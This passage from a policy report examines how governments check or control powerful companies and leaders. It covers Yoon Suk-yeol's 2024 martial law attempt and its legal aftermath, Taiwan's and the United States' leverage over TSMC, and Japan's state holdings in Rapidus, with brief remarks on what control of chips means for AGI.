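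Newstapa, an investigative newsroom, also obtained the military's 2023 handbook for martial law. Under the handbook, teams of soldiers and officials would censor newspapers, broadcasters and foreign reporters, and a separate team would monitor blogs, social media and YouTube. It lists 36 kinds of story to ban, including attacks on government policies. Under the martial law that began in 1979, censors reviewed 1.08 million articles in 15 months and deleted 29,000 of them.

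Yoon's government gave orders against particular news outlets. Newstapa reports that about three hours before he announced martial law, Yoon told the national police chief to take control of organisations such as the broadcaster MBC. According to an indictment that the South China Morning Post described, he then told the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, to cut off electricity and water to the newspapers *Hankyoreh* and *Kyunghyang*, to MBC, and to JTBC, the broadcaster whose reporting had helped to bring down Park.

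The minister telephoned the police chief at about 11.34 p.m. and the fire chief three minutes later, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Seok-yeol Indictment*. The fire chief told a parliamentary committee that he had been told to cooperate if the police asked for help with certain media outlets. No outlet lost power or water, and VOA found no evidence that troops went to MBC.

The big internet and telecoms companies never had to decide whether to obey orders. Naver and Kakao, the two main Korean platforms, said they received no directives and that heavy traffic caused their interruptions that night, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law sparks 'digital exodus' amid communication fears* (2024). The science ministry denied making any requests, and the three mobile companies said their networks ran normally. Many users didn't trust this, and Telegram, a messaging app with servers abroad,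 rose from around 50th to third among free apps in the Korean App Store.

The government had a legal way to shut down telecoms services. The Telecommunications Business Act lets the science minister restrict or suspend them in a war or similar emergency, as the minister explained in Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim*. Legal experts considered a nationwide shutdown very unlikely, but a communications scholar quoted by Biz Hankook thought that blocking the core network was entirely possible. KT's chief that night had got the job after Yoon's criticism helped to end his predecessor's hopes of a second term. That raises the question of whether he would have obeyed an order to cut off service, though no evidence suggests that he would have.

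### How the Assembly got to vote

Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly, at least 151, demand it. Soldiers and police surrounded the building, and citizens crowded around them. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members inside, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it at about 4.30 a.m.

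Several officers had slowed the operation. A colonel in the Capital Defense Command withheld permission for the special forces' helicopters to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, delaying them by roughly forty minutes. Another colonel told follow-up troops to wait before crossing the river to the Assembly. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the door and drag members out, and that he had not passed this on as an order. Yoon denied having ordered anyone to stop the vote.

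Yoon's subordinates also had a list of people to arrest. It named the speaker, party leaders, journalists and judges, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* and an earlier post, both on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The blog reports that arrest squads went out but detained nobody.

### Removal and trials

Removing Yoon took four months. An impeachment motion failed on December 7 because nearly all of his party's members walked out. A second passed on December 14 with 204 votes, four more than it needed.

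The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine justices, and a removal needs at least six votes. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies. The Assembly impeached Han too, and the next acting president appointed two justices. The terms of two others were due to end on April 18, 2025. If the Court had taken a few weeks longer to decide, it might have had too few justices to rule, much like Taiwan's court.

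On April 4 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon, finding that he had violated democratic principles and disrupted the constitutional order (Gong 2025, *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*). In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Court first held that it could review a declaration of martial law even though declaring it is a highly political decision. It also credited the Assembly's quick vote against martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

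A Seoul court gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). His first final conviction came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

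On December 4, 2026, an appeal court cut another of former president Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. Prosecutors in that case accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

Judges have not always sided with prosecutors. A week earlier the Supreme Court had confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge, holding that suspicion was not enough, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

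Yoon's ministers have also received long prison sentences. Han, the former prime minister, was sentenced to 23 years at first instance, The Korea Times reported. An appeal court raised Lee Sang-min's sentence from seven years to nine for his part in the insurrection, including the power and water orders, according to The Standard's *Seoul court extends ex-minister's term in martial law case*. He and the prosecution appealed again.

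In November 2026 an appeal court upheld Yoon's conviction for false statements in the 2022 campaign. If the conviction becomes final, his party must return 39.7 billion won in campaign money (Jung, 2026, *Yoon loses appeal in election law case*). That would give parties a financial reason to choose their next candidate carefully.

### Did the checks work?

There is a strong case that Korea's checks on its presidents work. Chun and Roh faced trial years after leaving office, but Park and Yoon lost power in the middle of their terms. In both cases, members of the president's own party supplied needed votes for impeachment, and the Constitutional Court, including justices the president had appointed, upheld it unanimously. Crowds put pressure on the Assembly without overthrowing it, and voters chose a new president within sixty days of the court's ruling. DW quotes President Lee Jae-myung, who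 won the 2025 election, as saying that without public resistance the damage to democracy would have been "irreparable". Lee gained from Yoon's fall, but the Constitutional Court's account of the night Yoon declared martial law is similar.

The argument against relying on these checks is that they acted late or depended on luck. Cho's call to CJ stayed secret for more than three years. No company complained publicly about the foundations before journalists found out, and no shareholder's lawsuit reversed the Samsung merger. The office-holder fell each time, but the company kept its gains, and pardons shortened most of the sentences. Only one of Yoon's prison terms is final, and a future president may pardon him.

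Yoon's attempt also failed by a narrow margin. If the helicopters had arrived forty minutes earlier, or if one general had passed on an order, soldiers might have been inside the chamber before 151 members were. Officers could delay Yoon by hesitating because he needed them to act, and he would not have needed them if AI systems had done the same work on command.

Others think that, although Yoon's plan was poor, so many people resisted or dragged their feet that a smarter plotter might have met the same resistance. Nobody can test this, but the officers had reasons to hesitate. They had grown up in a democracy and knew that courts had jailed Chun and Roh for using troops in the same way, and some of them asked that night whether their orders were legal. On this view, the trials of the 1990s did restrain soldiers in 2024, despite the pardons.

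Both arguments are partly right, because the two presidents abused different kinds of power. Yoon publicly gave orders to people who could refuse them, and the response took hours. It took years to respond to Park's private meetings with the chaebol, in which each side could expect something from the other. Korea's checks have so far been much better at stopping a president who gives orders than at undoing a deal between a president and a company.

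## Taiwan's hold on TSMC in the AI boom, 2020 to 2026

TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that AI developers use to train frontier models, including Nvidia's. It earned US$55.21 billion on sales of US$122.42 billion in 2025, according to the minutes of its shareholders' meeting (TSMC, 2026). Governments gained influence over LG in 1999 and TEPCO in 2012 because the companies were short of money. TSMC has not been short of money for decades, so Taiwan's government has to rely on a small shareholding and on its laws. Since 2020 the American government, which owns no TSMC shares, has competed with Taiwan's for influence over the company.

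### One seat out of ten

The Taiwanese state holds its TSMC shares through the National Development Fund, the Cabinet's investment fund that helped to found the company. According to TSMC's annual report, the Fund had 1,653,709,980 shares, or 6.38% of the company, in December 2025, the same number of shares as a year earlier. This makes Taiwan's government TSMC's largest single shareholder, ahead of the government of Singapore, which has 2.08%. The only larger entry on the list of shareholders is the depositary for the New York receipts, which belong to many different owners.

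TSMC's *Board Structure* lists ten directors, seven of them independent. The Fund's representative is Chun-Hsien Yeh, an economist who heads the National Development Council, the Cabinet's planning agency. He replaced Chin-Ching Liu on September 1, 2025. Liu had replaced Ming-Hsin Kung in June 2024, two days after shareholders elected Kung. Taiwanese company law lets an institutional shareholder change its representative at any time, so whoever runs the planning agency in effect holds the seat.

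Taiwan requires cumulative voting, so a shareholder can be sure of one of ten board seats only with more than one eleventh of the votes cast, about 9.1%. The Fund owns 6.38% of all shares, which is enough only if fewer than about 70% of shares vote. At a turnout of 85%, it would have 7.5% of the votes. A state-run labour pension fund owns another 1.20%, and together the two would be sure of a seat at any turnout below about 83%. At higher turnouts, the other shareholders could together keep the official off the board.

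Those shareholders would still find it hard to keep the official off the board. If the Fund gave all its votes to one candidate, the others would have to give more votes to each of ten rivals, which would require the owners of about 64% of all TSMC's shares to divide their votes almost evenly. Nobody has tried this. When TSMC's board nominated ten candidates for its ten seats in 2024, no shareholder proposed anyone else. The next election is due by June 2027.

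The board appoints and dismisses senior managers and approves large investments. The government's seat gives it one of ten votes on these decisions and early information about them. In June 2024 the new board unanimously chose C.C. Wei as both chairman and chief executive. In May 2026 it approved up to US$20 billion more for TSMC's factories in Arizona (TSMC, 2026). The official on the board therefore hears about foreign investments before the economics ministry reviews them. Kung, the Fund's former representative, has headed that ministry since September 2025.

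Officials have also discussed the board's plans in public. In August 2025, Liu told Japanese reporters that TSMC would hold a board meeting in Kumamoto, where it has a factory, and discuss its Japanese production there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to hold board meeting in Kumamoto in 2026* (2025).

The government has an informal link to a second director. Chuan Lin, one of the seven independents, is a senior adviser to the president and a former premier and finance minister. The independence rules exclude representatives of government shareholders and employees of any owner of 5% or more, according to TSMC's governance report, but they don't exclude former premiers. Even if Lin always voted with Yeh, they would have two votes out of ten. Five of the other directors are American.

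### Rules on taking technology abroad

Taiwan's strongest powers over TSMC come from regulation, not from the government's shares in the company. A Taiwanese company needs the economics ministry's approval for any large investment abroad. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let the ministry refuse an investment that would endanger national security or harm economic development.

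Officials use this review to keep TSMC's foreign factories technically behind those in Taiwan. They first described the limit as "N-1", meaning that a process could go abroad once TSMC had a newer one running at home. In late 2025 a deputy head of the science council described it as "N-2", or two generations behind.

The N-2 rule requires TSMC's overseas production to stay at least two generations behind its production in Taiwan, so its effect depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and planned to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2027. That would be too early under the rule, because TSMC doesn't plan to mass-produce its next full generation, A14, until 2028, unless officials counted an improved version of the 2-nanometre process as a new generation. Taiwan's government can therefore loosen the limit to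 please the United States without changing any law.

The fines are also tiny for TSMC. Under the 2025 amendment, a company that ignores an order to correct a harmful investment faces repeated fines of up to NT$10 million. TSMC made a net profit of NT$1,717.88 billion in 2025, or about NT$10 million every three minutes. If the limit works, it is because TSMC's directors do not want to break the law openly and the company needs many other things from the government.

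Taiwan has applied its limits most firmly to China. TSMC's factory in Nanjing makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind the newest. The American government also wants that factory to stay behind, so the Nanjing case doesn't show whether Taiwan could enforce a limit that the Americans opposed. The ministry is not known to have refused any of TSMC's plans for Arizona.

The government can also control where finished chips go. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to a list of buyers to whom Taiwanese firms may not sell strategic goods without a licence. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had been trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of its capital. It suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan could risk this because South Africa buys few chips. Making the same threat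 against the United States or Japan would lose TSMC most of its customers.

### The stolen 2-nanometre secrets

In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to create a crime of economic espionage. Anyone who steals trade secrets in a "core key technology" for a foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison, and taking such secrets for use outside Taiwan is a separate offence. The government published its first list of these technologies in December 2023, with 22 entries that included processes for making chips of 14 nanometres or smaller.

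The first prosecution began when TSMC noticed unusual access to its files in July 2025 and told prosecutors. They found that a former TSMC engineer had gone to work for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking equipment, and had asked former colleagues for information on the 2-nanometre process. According to the prosecutors, the engineer wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for mass production. In August they charged three people and asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years.

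That December prosecutors also charged the subsidiary for allegedly not doing enough to prevent the theft and sought a fine of NT$120 million. Tokyo Electron had dismissed the employee and said it found no sign that secrets had reached other companies. A court convicted the subsidiary, and Wei spoke about Tokyo Electron at TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC株主総会 過去1年で株価150％上昇 魏会長、東京エレクトロンにも言及／台湾* (2026).

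UMC resisted the prosecution of its founders, but in this case TSMC asked for the state's help and got it. The law protected TSMC against a supplier from a friendly country, not only against China. The government and TSMC both want the newest process to stay secret, so the Act is a poor measure of whether either could refuse the other.

TSMC's and the Taiwanese government's interests also coincided over Wei-Jen Lo, a senior vice-president who retired in July 2025 and joined the American chipmaker Intel that autumn. TSMC sued him in November, and prosecutors searched his homes within days. Intel said the allegations had no merit. The American government, Taiwan's main protector, had bought about a tenth of Intel in August, so Taiwanese prosecutors were investigating an employee of a company it partly owned.

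A secrecy law that suits both a company and the state could make collusion between them harder to detect. TSMC's engineers know that they could go to prison for years for copying files, which is reasonable when the files describe how to etch a chip. If a government gave an AI developer's work the same protection, the law would deter thieves but could also deter an employee from telling a legislator about a secret agreement between the developer and a minister. This is an inference, and nobody in the 2-nanometre case was a whistleblower.

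### Electricity, water and land

TSMC's main factories can't move, and they depend on the state for electricity, water and land. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity and buys most of it from Taipower, a state company whose prices the government sets through a review committee. In 2024 the government raised prices sharply for the largest industrial users. TSMC's most advanced factories are in state-run science parks, where companies lease their land.

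Officials used this power in the drought of 2021, when they stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for cities and factories. In central Taiwan they also made big industrial users cut their consumption by 15%, and chipmakers brought in water by lorry. The government could have cut TSMC's supply much further, but it put most of the shortage on farmers and compensated them. Turning off TSMC's water would damage the exports and tax revenue on which the government depends.

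Local residents have blocked TSMC's plans more effectively than ministers have. In 2023 the authorities planned to extend a science park at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, largely by taking private land. Residents protested, and in October TSMC announced that it would no longer consider building there. The residents were outside the partnership between state and company, yet they undid a project that TSMC, the science park's managers and the Cabinet had all wanted. They could do so because the landowners, unlike the Korean pensioners in the Samsung merger, could see what they would lose.

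### American rules, tariffs and factories

The American government's influence over TSMC comes from the company's machines and customers. Many of the tools and much of the software for making advanced chips are American, and the United States claims the right to control what foreign factories make with them. On May 15, 2020, its Commerce Department extended this control to chips for Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer with about a seventh of its sales. The same day, TSMC announced that it would build its first factory in Arizona, for $12 billion. It also stopped taking Huawei's orders. In November 2024 the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and TSMC complied.

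Customers in North America now provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. President Donald Trump had accused Taiwan of taking America's chip industry. In August 2025 he threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips but promised to exempt companies that built factories in the United States. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on a general tariff of 15% for Taiwanese goods. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and those building chip plants there could import set quantities of chips free of the special duties.

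TSMC's planned investment in the United States rose with this pressure, reaching $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025, when Wei announced the new total beside Trump at the White House. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026) reports that TSMC added another $100 billion on July 16, 2026, for a total of $265 billion. TSMC says that it builds in Arizona because its customers want it to, and the demand for AI chips makes this plausible. But if cost were its only concern, TSMC would probably have built more of these factories in Taiwan, where construction is cheaper and most of its engineers live.

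Taiwan's Cabinet responded in July that it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States and supported more factories at home. It also promised to work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Officials repeated a "three priorities" principle, under which Taiwan keeps the largest production capacity and the newest processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026). Officials did not threaten to refuse the investment.

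Taiwan's government has sometimes refused the Americans directly. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice-premier said her negotiators had never agreed to this and would not. For a government that relies on American weapons, rejecting a proposed quota is easier than forbidding a $100 billion investment by the island's largest company.

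At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase in Phoenix on December 4, 2026, Trump said that TSMC was investing $365 billion. The company confirmed that the figure was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that the White House repeated the higher number the next day. Despite TSMC's correction, Trump may use that number as the starting point for his next demand.

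Foreign investors also own most of TSMC. Their share fell to about 68% in December 2026, the lowest since 2005, according to China Money Network's *TSMC Faces China Risks as Foreign Investors Retreat From Taiwan Shares* (2026). This does not give any foreign government control, because no single foreign owner has more than a few per cent and most of them care about profits. But if managers sacrificed profits for Taiwan's security, they would have to explain why to mostly foreign shareholders.

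Foreign ownership of TSMC fell partly because of domestic buying. Small Taiwanese investors bought heavily, and a state stabilisation fund, which buys shares to support the market when prices fall, also bought TSMC stock. The fund made about NT$7.7 billion on its latest intervention, partly from TSMC shares, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC helps stabilization fund net NT$7.7 billion in market intervention* (2026).

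The government's dependence on TSMC is growing too. TSMC makes up more than 40% of the main Taiwanese share index, so a minister who clashed with the company would risk the savings of millions of voters. In 2025 it paid shareholders NT$18 a share, which gave the government's National Development Fund nearly NT$30 billion (almost US$1 billion).

### Is this control?

Taiwan's government has a partial veto over what TSMC does but little power to direct it. With a 6.38% stake and strong export laws, it can probably keep the newest chipmaking process at home for a few years, and it can delay a factory abroad. But it can't appoint the chief executive, tell TSMC whom to supply or make it build a plant it doesn't want.

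The same five questions can be asked about the American government.

| Question | Taiwan's government | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders? | No. It has one vote in ten on the board. | No. It owns no shares. |
| Can it cut off money, licences or chips? | Not money. It can withhold permits, land and power, at great cost to itself. | Yes. It can block equipment and customers, and tax imports. |
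| Can the firm refuse and survive? | Probably, on investment abroad. Its main factories cannot leave, however. | Hardly, since most of its customers are American. |
| Can the firm buy policy? | It rarely needs to, because the economy depends on it. | It pledged factories and got lower tariffs. |
| Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement? | Yes, as the UMC rulings and the Longtan protest suggest. | American courts and voters can. Taiwanese ones cannot. |

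By this comparison, the American government has more influence over TSMC than the Taiwanese government, which founded it. The Americans have so far got money and factories but not the newest technology, which Taiwan has kept at home. But much of that technology stays in Taiwan because TSMC's research engineers are there and moving a new process takes years, so the company would probably keep it there for a while even without a law.

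The fifth question also shows a weakness. If a president in Taipei presses TSMC, Taiwanese legislators can summon ministers and voters can remove the president's party, but when the pressure comes from Washington, the people most affected cannot vote in US elections. Competition between two governments makes it harder for either to command a company, but it doesn't necessarily make the company more answerable to the public.

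### The legislature and emergency powers

The opposition's control of the legislature limits what President Lai Ching-te can do with TSMC. His government would need opposition votes to write stricter export laws, fund a larger shareholding through the budget or take new powers over chip production. Opposition politicians have also attacked Lai for giving the Americans too much. After the White House announcement in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC. This led Lai and Wei to explain the deal in public, where Lai said that the government had not come under American pressure over the investment, but TSMC didn't change its plans.

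Taiwan's mobilisation law lets the government requisition goods and direct factories in wartime, but only after the president issues an emergency decree. The constitution requires the president to submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature refuses to confirm it. With the opposition in the majority, President Lai could not hold TSMC's factories for long under a false pretext. Korean legislators ended martial law with a similar vote, but they needed only a few hours, so Taiwan's check could be much slower. It would also be weaker if the president's party had a majority.

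The Constitutional Court is a less certain check after its long shutdown in 2025. Ordinary and administrative courts have kept working, so TSMC could challenge a refused permit. But if it thought the law itself was unconstitutional, there might be no court able to rule on that.

### What control of chips gives over AGI

Whoever controls the manufacture of advanced processors can slow everyone who trains frontier models. While demand exceeds supply, TSMC's decisions about whose orders to fill first help determine how fast each AI company can grow. A government that could dictate those decisions could favour one developer over another. No current Taiwanese law clearly gives the government that power in peacetime, but a ministry might achieve something similar through informal requests, as Japan's industry ministry once did with importers.

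Judging from how the industry works, this power has several limits, though they have not been tested. A government can withhold only chips that TSMC has not yet delivered. Processors already in data centres abroad will keep working for years, so stopping supply would delay rivals without taking away the computing power they have. It would also hurt many others, because TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, including makers of phones and cars. TSMC itself depends on Dutch lithography machines, American software and Korean memory.

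Making chips also gives TSMC no access to the AI that runs on them. TSMC has no copy of the models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train, and it does not operate their data centres. No Taiwanese company makes a frontier model. If AGI works as a loyal workforce for whoever commands it, the Taiwanese government could limit the size of that workforce or delay it, but could not command it.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers and customers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He was talking about a Chinese invasion, but the argument also applies to a Taiwanese president who sent in soldiers. Foreign suppliers could stop servicing the machines, and production would soon fall. The president could still threaten other countries with a chip shortage, which might provide a lot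 of leverage in a crisis.

The position would change if the same people controlled both the chips and a leading model. The American government is closer to this than Taiwan's, since the leading AI companies are American and TSMC is building more factories in Arizona each year. Every advanced plant that moves there weakens Taiwan's veto and leaves fewer governments able to refuse. Keeping production in Taiwan therefore has some value as a check on American power over AI, apart from Taiwan's own reasons for wanting it. That value depends on Taiwan being able to refuse demands from the United States, its protector. It has done so over quotas but not over any of TSMC's American factories.

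## Japan's return to state ownership, 2020 to 2026

The Japanese state took over Resona and TEPCO because they were failing. Since 2020 it has also bought into companies that were not failing, mainly to secure technologies that officials want made in Japan. In 2024 a fund under METI, the industry ministry, paid about 900 billion yen for JSR, which makes the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use. In 2026 the state became the largest shareholder of Rapidus, a new chipmaker, and began funding Noetra, a new AI company. Before these deals, METI had interfered at Toshiba, where it owned no shares.

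### How METI helped Toshiba against its own shareholders

Toshiba builds nuclear reactors, defence equipment and ordinary machinery. In 2017, after its American nuclear business went bankrupt, it raised 600 billion yen by selling new shares to foreign investment funds. Some foreign shareholders soon wanted changes. After a Toshiba subsidiary booked fictitious sales, Effissimo, a Singapore fund with about 15% of the company, nominated its own board candidates at the annual meeting of July 2020.

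The chief executive, Nobuaki Kurumatani, kept his seat with about 58% of the votes, and Effissimo's candidates lost. Effissimo doubted that Toshiba had run the vote fairly. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2021, shareholders appointed three lawyers to investigate, against management's advice.

In their report that June, the lawyers found that Toshiba's managers had asked METI for help and that officials had worked closely with them to influence how foreign shareholders voted. Officials used a newly tightened foreign investment law to press Effissimo to drop its proposals. Since 2020, foreign investors have generally needed a government review before buying 1% of a listed company in a sensitive industry, down from 10%. A METI adviser also contacted Harvard University's endowment fund, which owned about 4% of Toshiba and did not vote. The lawyers concluded that the meeting had not been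 fair.

Harvard's shares would not have been enough to remove Kurumatani. But METI had used a power meant for national security to protect a manager's job, much as it had threatened in 1965 to use coal permits to enforce a steel cartel. This time the company had asked for help, and the pressure was on its shareholders. The episode is the clearest recent Japanese case of a ministry and a company colluding against outsiders.

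Kurumatani had already resigned in April 2021, after his former employer, the investment firm CVC, offered to buy Toshiba. Shareholders voted out the board chairman two weeks after the report. The industry minister defended his officials and declined to investigate them, and the ministry faced few consequences.

Shareholders, not the Diet or a court, uncovered the collusion. They could do so because Toshiba was a listed company with large foreign owners. In 2023 a group of Japanese investors bought Toshiba, including those owners' shares, for about 2 trillion yen and took it off the stock market. Rapidus and Noetra have never been listed, and their shareholders are mostly large Japanese companies that deal with METI regularly.

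### How the state came to own part of Rapidus

Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 with about 7 billion yen. They wanted it to make 2-nanometre chips, which only a few companies in the world can make, using technology licensed from IBM. The state paid for nearly all of the early work through research contracts, which gave it no shares in the company. According to METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), the contracts were worth up to 1,722.5 billion yen by the end of fiscal 2025, and the ministry approved another 631.5 billion for fiscal 2026, for a total of about 2.35 trillion yen, or roughly $15 billion.

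The government needed a new law to own shares, so in April 2025 the Diet amended the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing to let the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to METI, invest in chipmakers. The lawmakers had Rapidus in mind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Demand "Golden Share" in Semiconductor Firm Rapidus*. Rapidus says METI still held an open competition for the investment that autumn and chose Rapidus on November 21.

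The IPA invested 100 billion yen in Rapidus in February 2026, and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion, for a total of 267.6 billion. The companies invested more than the 130 billion originally expected, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). They may have believed in the project, but officials had also been directly persuading companies to invest, as Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reports. The Taiwanese government also persuaded companies to invest in TSMC in 1987.

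The 32 companies counted as private investors include the Development Bank of Japan, which the state owns outright, and the telecoms company NTT, in which it owns about a third.

In June the IPA invested another 150 billion yen, or $943 million, according to Rapidus (2026). The state has now paid 250 billion of the about 425 billion yen that Rapidus has raised by selling shares.

### What 11.5%, 40% and 60% of the votes can do

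The state has paid for 59% of the company but has 11.5% of the votes, because most of its shares carry no votes in ordinary times. Asia Business Daily put the value of its voting shares at just over 20 billion yen.

The limit comes from METI's published conditions for the investment. They make the state the largest voter by letting the IPA have one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder, regardless of how many shares the IPA buys. An 11.5% limit therefore implies that the largest private shareholder has about 10.5% of the votes.

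If Rapidus gets into serious trouble, the IPA can convert its other shares into voting ones. In February, this would have given it up to 40% of the votes, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, and officials expected the figure to reach 60% after a further 150 billion yen. After the June investment, which did not trigger the conversion, Jiji Press reported that the government could hold up to 60% of the votes if Rapidus ran into financial trouble and would otherwise stay at 11.5%.

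The table shows what these percentages mean under Japanese company law if every shareholder votes, which is likely in a company with a few dozen owners.

| State's votes | Electing or removing directors (more than half needed) | Mergers and changes to the articles (two thirds needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Needs more than 38.5% from others | Needs nearly 22% from others to block |
| 40% | Needs more than 10% from others | Can block alone |
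| 60% | Can decide alone | Can block alone, and needs about 7% from others to pass |

At 11.5%, the state cannot pass or block any Rapidus shareholder resolution by itself. At 60%, it could replace the whole board at a single shareholder meeting. With two thirds, it could also merge Rapidus with another company or sell the business. The state would reach two thirds if it bought another 100 billion yen of shares at a similar price while private investors bought none. Jiji Press reported that the government may do something similar by exchanging state-owned assets at the factory for shares.

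Private investment would reduce the state's share of the votes. Rapidus wants private shareholders to invest a total of about 1 trillion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). If they do, and the state buys nothing more, its 250 billion yen would give it only about 20% of the votes even after conversion.

### The golden share

The IPA also has a golden share, which lets it veto thirteen kinds of decision listed in METI's conditions, including winding up the company, issuing new shares, buying other companies, merging, and selling assets or signing contracts that involve core technology. The IPA can also veto the appointment or dismissal of directors, but only while some private shareholder has at least 5% of the votes. One now has about 10%, so this veto applies.

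These vetoes are mostly meant to keep the technology and the company in Japanese hands. They don't cover prices, ordinary supply contracts or the choice of customers, unless a contract involves core technology. A minister could not use the golden share to order Rapidus to favour one AI developer. But a veto over directors can become a way of choosing them, because the other shareholders have a reason to ask the ministry beforehand whom it would accept.

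The state, which has 11.5% of the votes, can also break a deadlock among shareholders through the IPA, a power that has had less attention. If the shareholders disagree for so long that they cannot elect directors, issue shares or prepare the company for the stock market, the IPA may settle the matter itself after consulting them.

### Who decides that Rapidus is in trouble?

The Industrial Structure Council, a panel that advises the industry minister, drew up these terms in November 2025. It described three kinds of emergency in which the state may convert its shares:

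1. Rapidus is likely to become insolvent in the short or medium term, even after trying to improve its business.
2. A leading executive cannot work for a long period, for example because of illness.
3. Rapidus has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

Talks with the company must also have failed to produce a clear prospect of improvement. The state should then consult the other investors in good faith, and the council wanted the state to have two thirds of the votes, or as close to that as its shareholding allows.

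Some of these conditions are matters of fact, but others need judgement, such as whether insolvency is likely or a breach is serious. The council named no court, auditor or arbitrator that must agree with those judgements. The right belongs to the IPA, which answers to METI, so in practice the ministry would probably decide. A shareholder who disagreed could sue, but the government might replace the board before a judge ruled.

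METI could trigger the insolvency condition itself, which is a greater risk for Rapidus than for an established company. Rapidus needs public money every year until about fiscal 2029, when it expects its operations to start bringing in more cash than they use. If METI held back a payment, the company would soon be close to insolvency, and the ministry could then claim the votes. Nothing suggests that officials plan this, but Korean governments used a similar position against Kukje and LG when they controlled the banks.

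The terms contain some protection against this. The council asked the government to set and publish criteria for using its votes and its golden share in normal times. It also made support depend on budgets passed by the Diet and a new check of the company's progress. The council did not recommend a government director on the board, but left the question open for later.

### Why METI wanted so few votes

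The council gave two main reasons for keeping the state's votes low. Chipmaking changes quickly, so managers need to decide quickly. And politics and diplomacy might make it harder for a company that the Japanese government visibly controlled to win customers and raise money. The second reason matters more for separation. An American chip designer sending its plans to Rapidus has to trust that no ministry will read them, so the need for foreign customers gives officials a reason for restraint. Evans found something similar in Korea, where companies that sold abroad were harder to run for officials' benefit.

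METI could also have wanted the votes. It has put in far more money than anyone else, and the council said that the sums involved and economic security required some voting power. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed, which is hard to reconcile with letting private managers fail.

Takeo Doi, an economist at Keio University, told the newspaper Nikkei that joint public and private investment had often produced an "irresponsible governance structure", and that someone should decide which side leads. Minoru Shimamoto of Hitotsubashi University suggested that this matters less than it seems, because the state cannot control every part of management even if it leads, and success will depend on the company's own decisions. Asia Business Daily reported both comments.

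Recent history supports Doi's view. In December 2018 all nine private-sector directors of Japan Investment Corporation, the state fund that later bought JSR, resigned together after METI withdrew a pay deal it had offered them. They were able to refuse the ministry, but the fund could barely operate for a year afterwards. Rapidus would be much harder to restart if its engineers left together.

The state has more influence over Rapidus through its contracts than through its shareholder votes. Even without shares, METI could change the company's plans by delaying a contract. The ministry has committed more than nine times as much to Rapidus in research funding as in share purchases. Outside experts review the research each year, and Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports that the ministry plans about 300 billion yen for fiscal 2027. The government also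 plans to guarantee some of the more than 2 trillion yen that Rapidus hopes to borrow.

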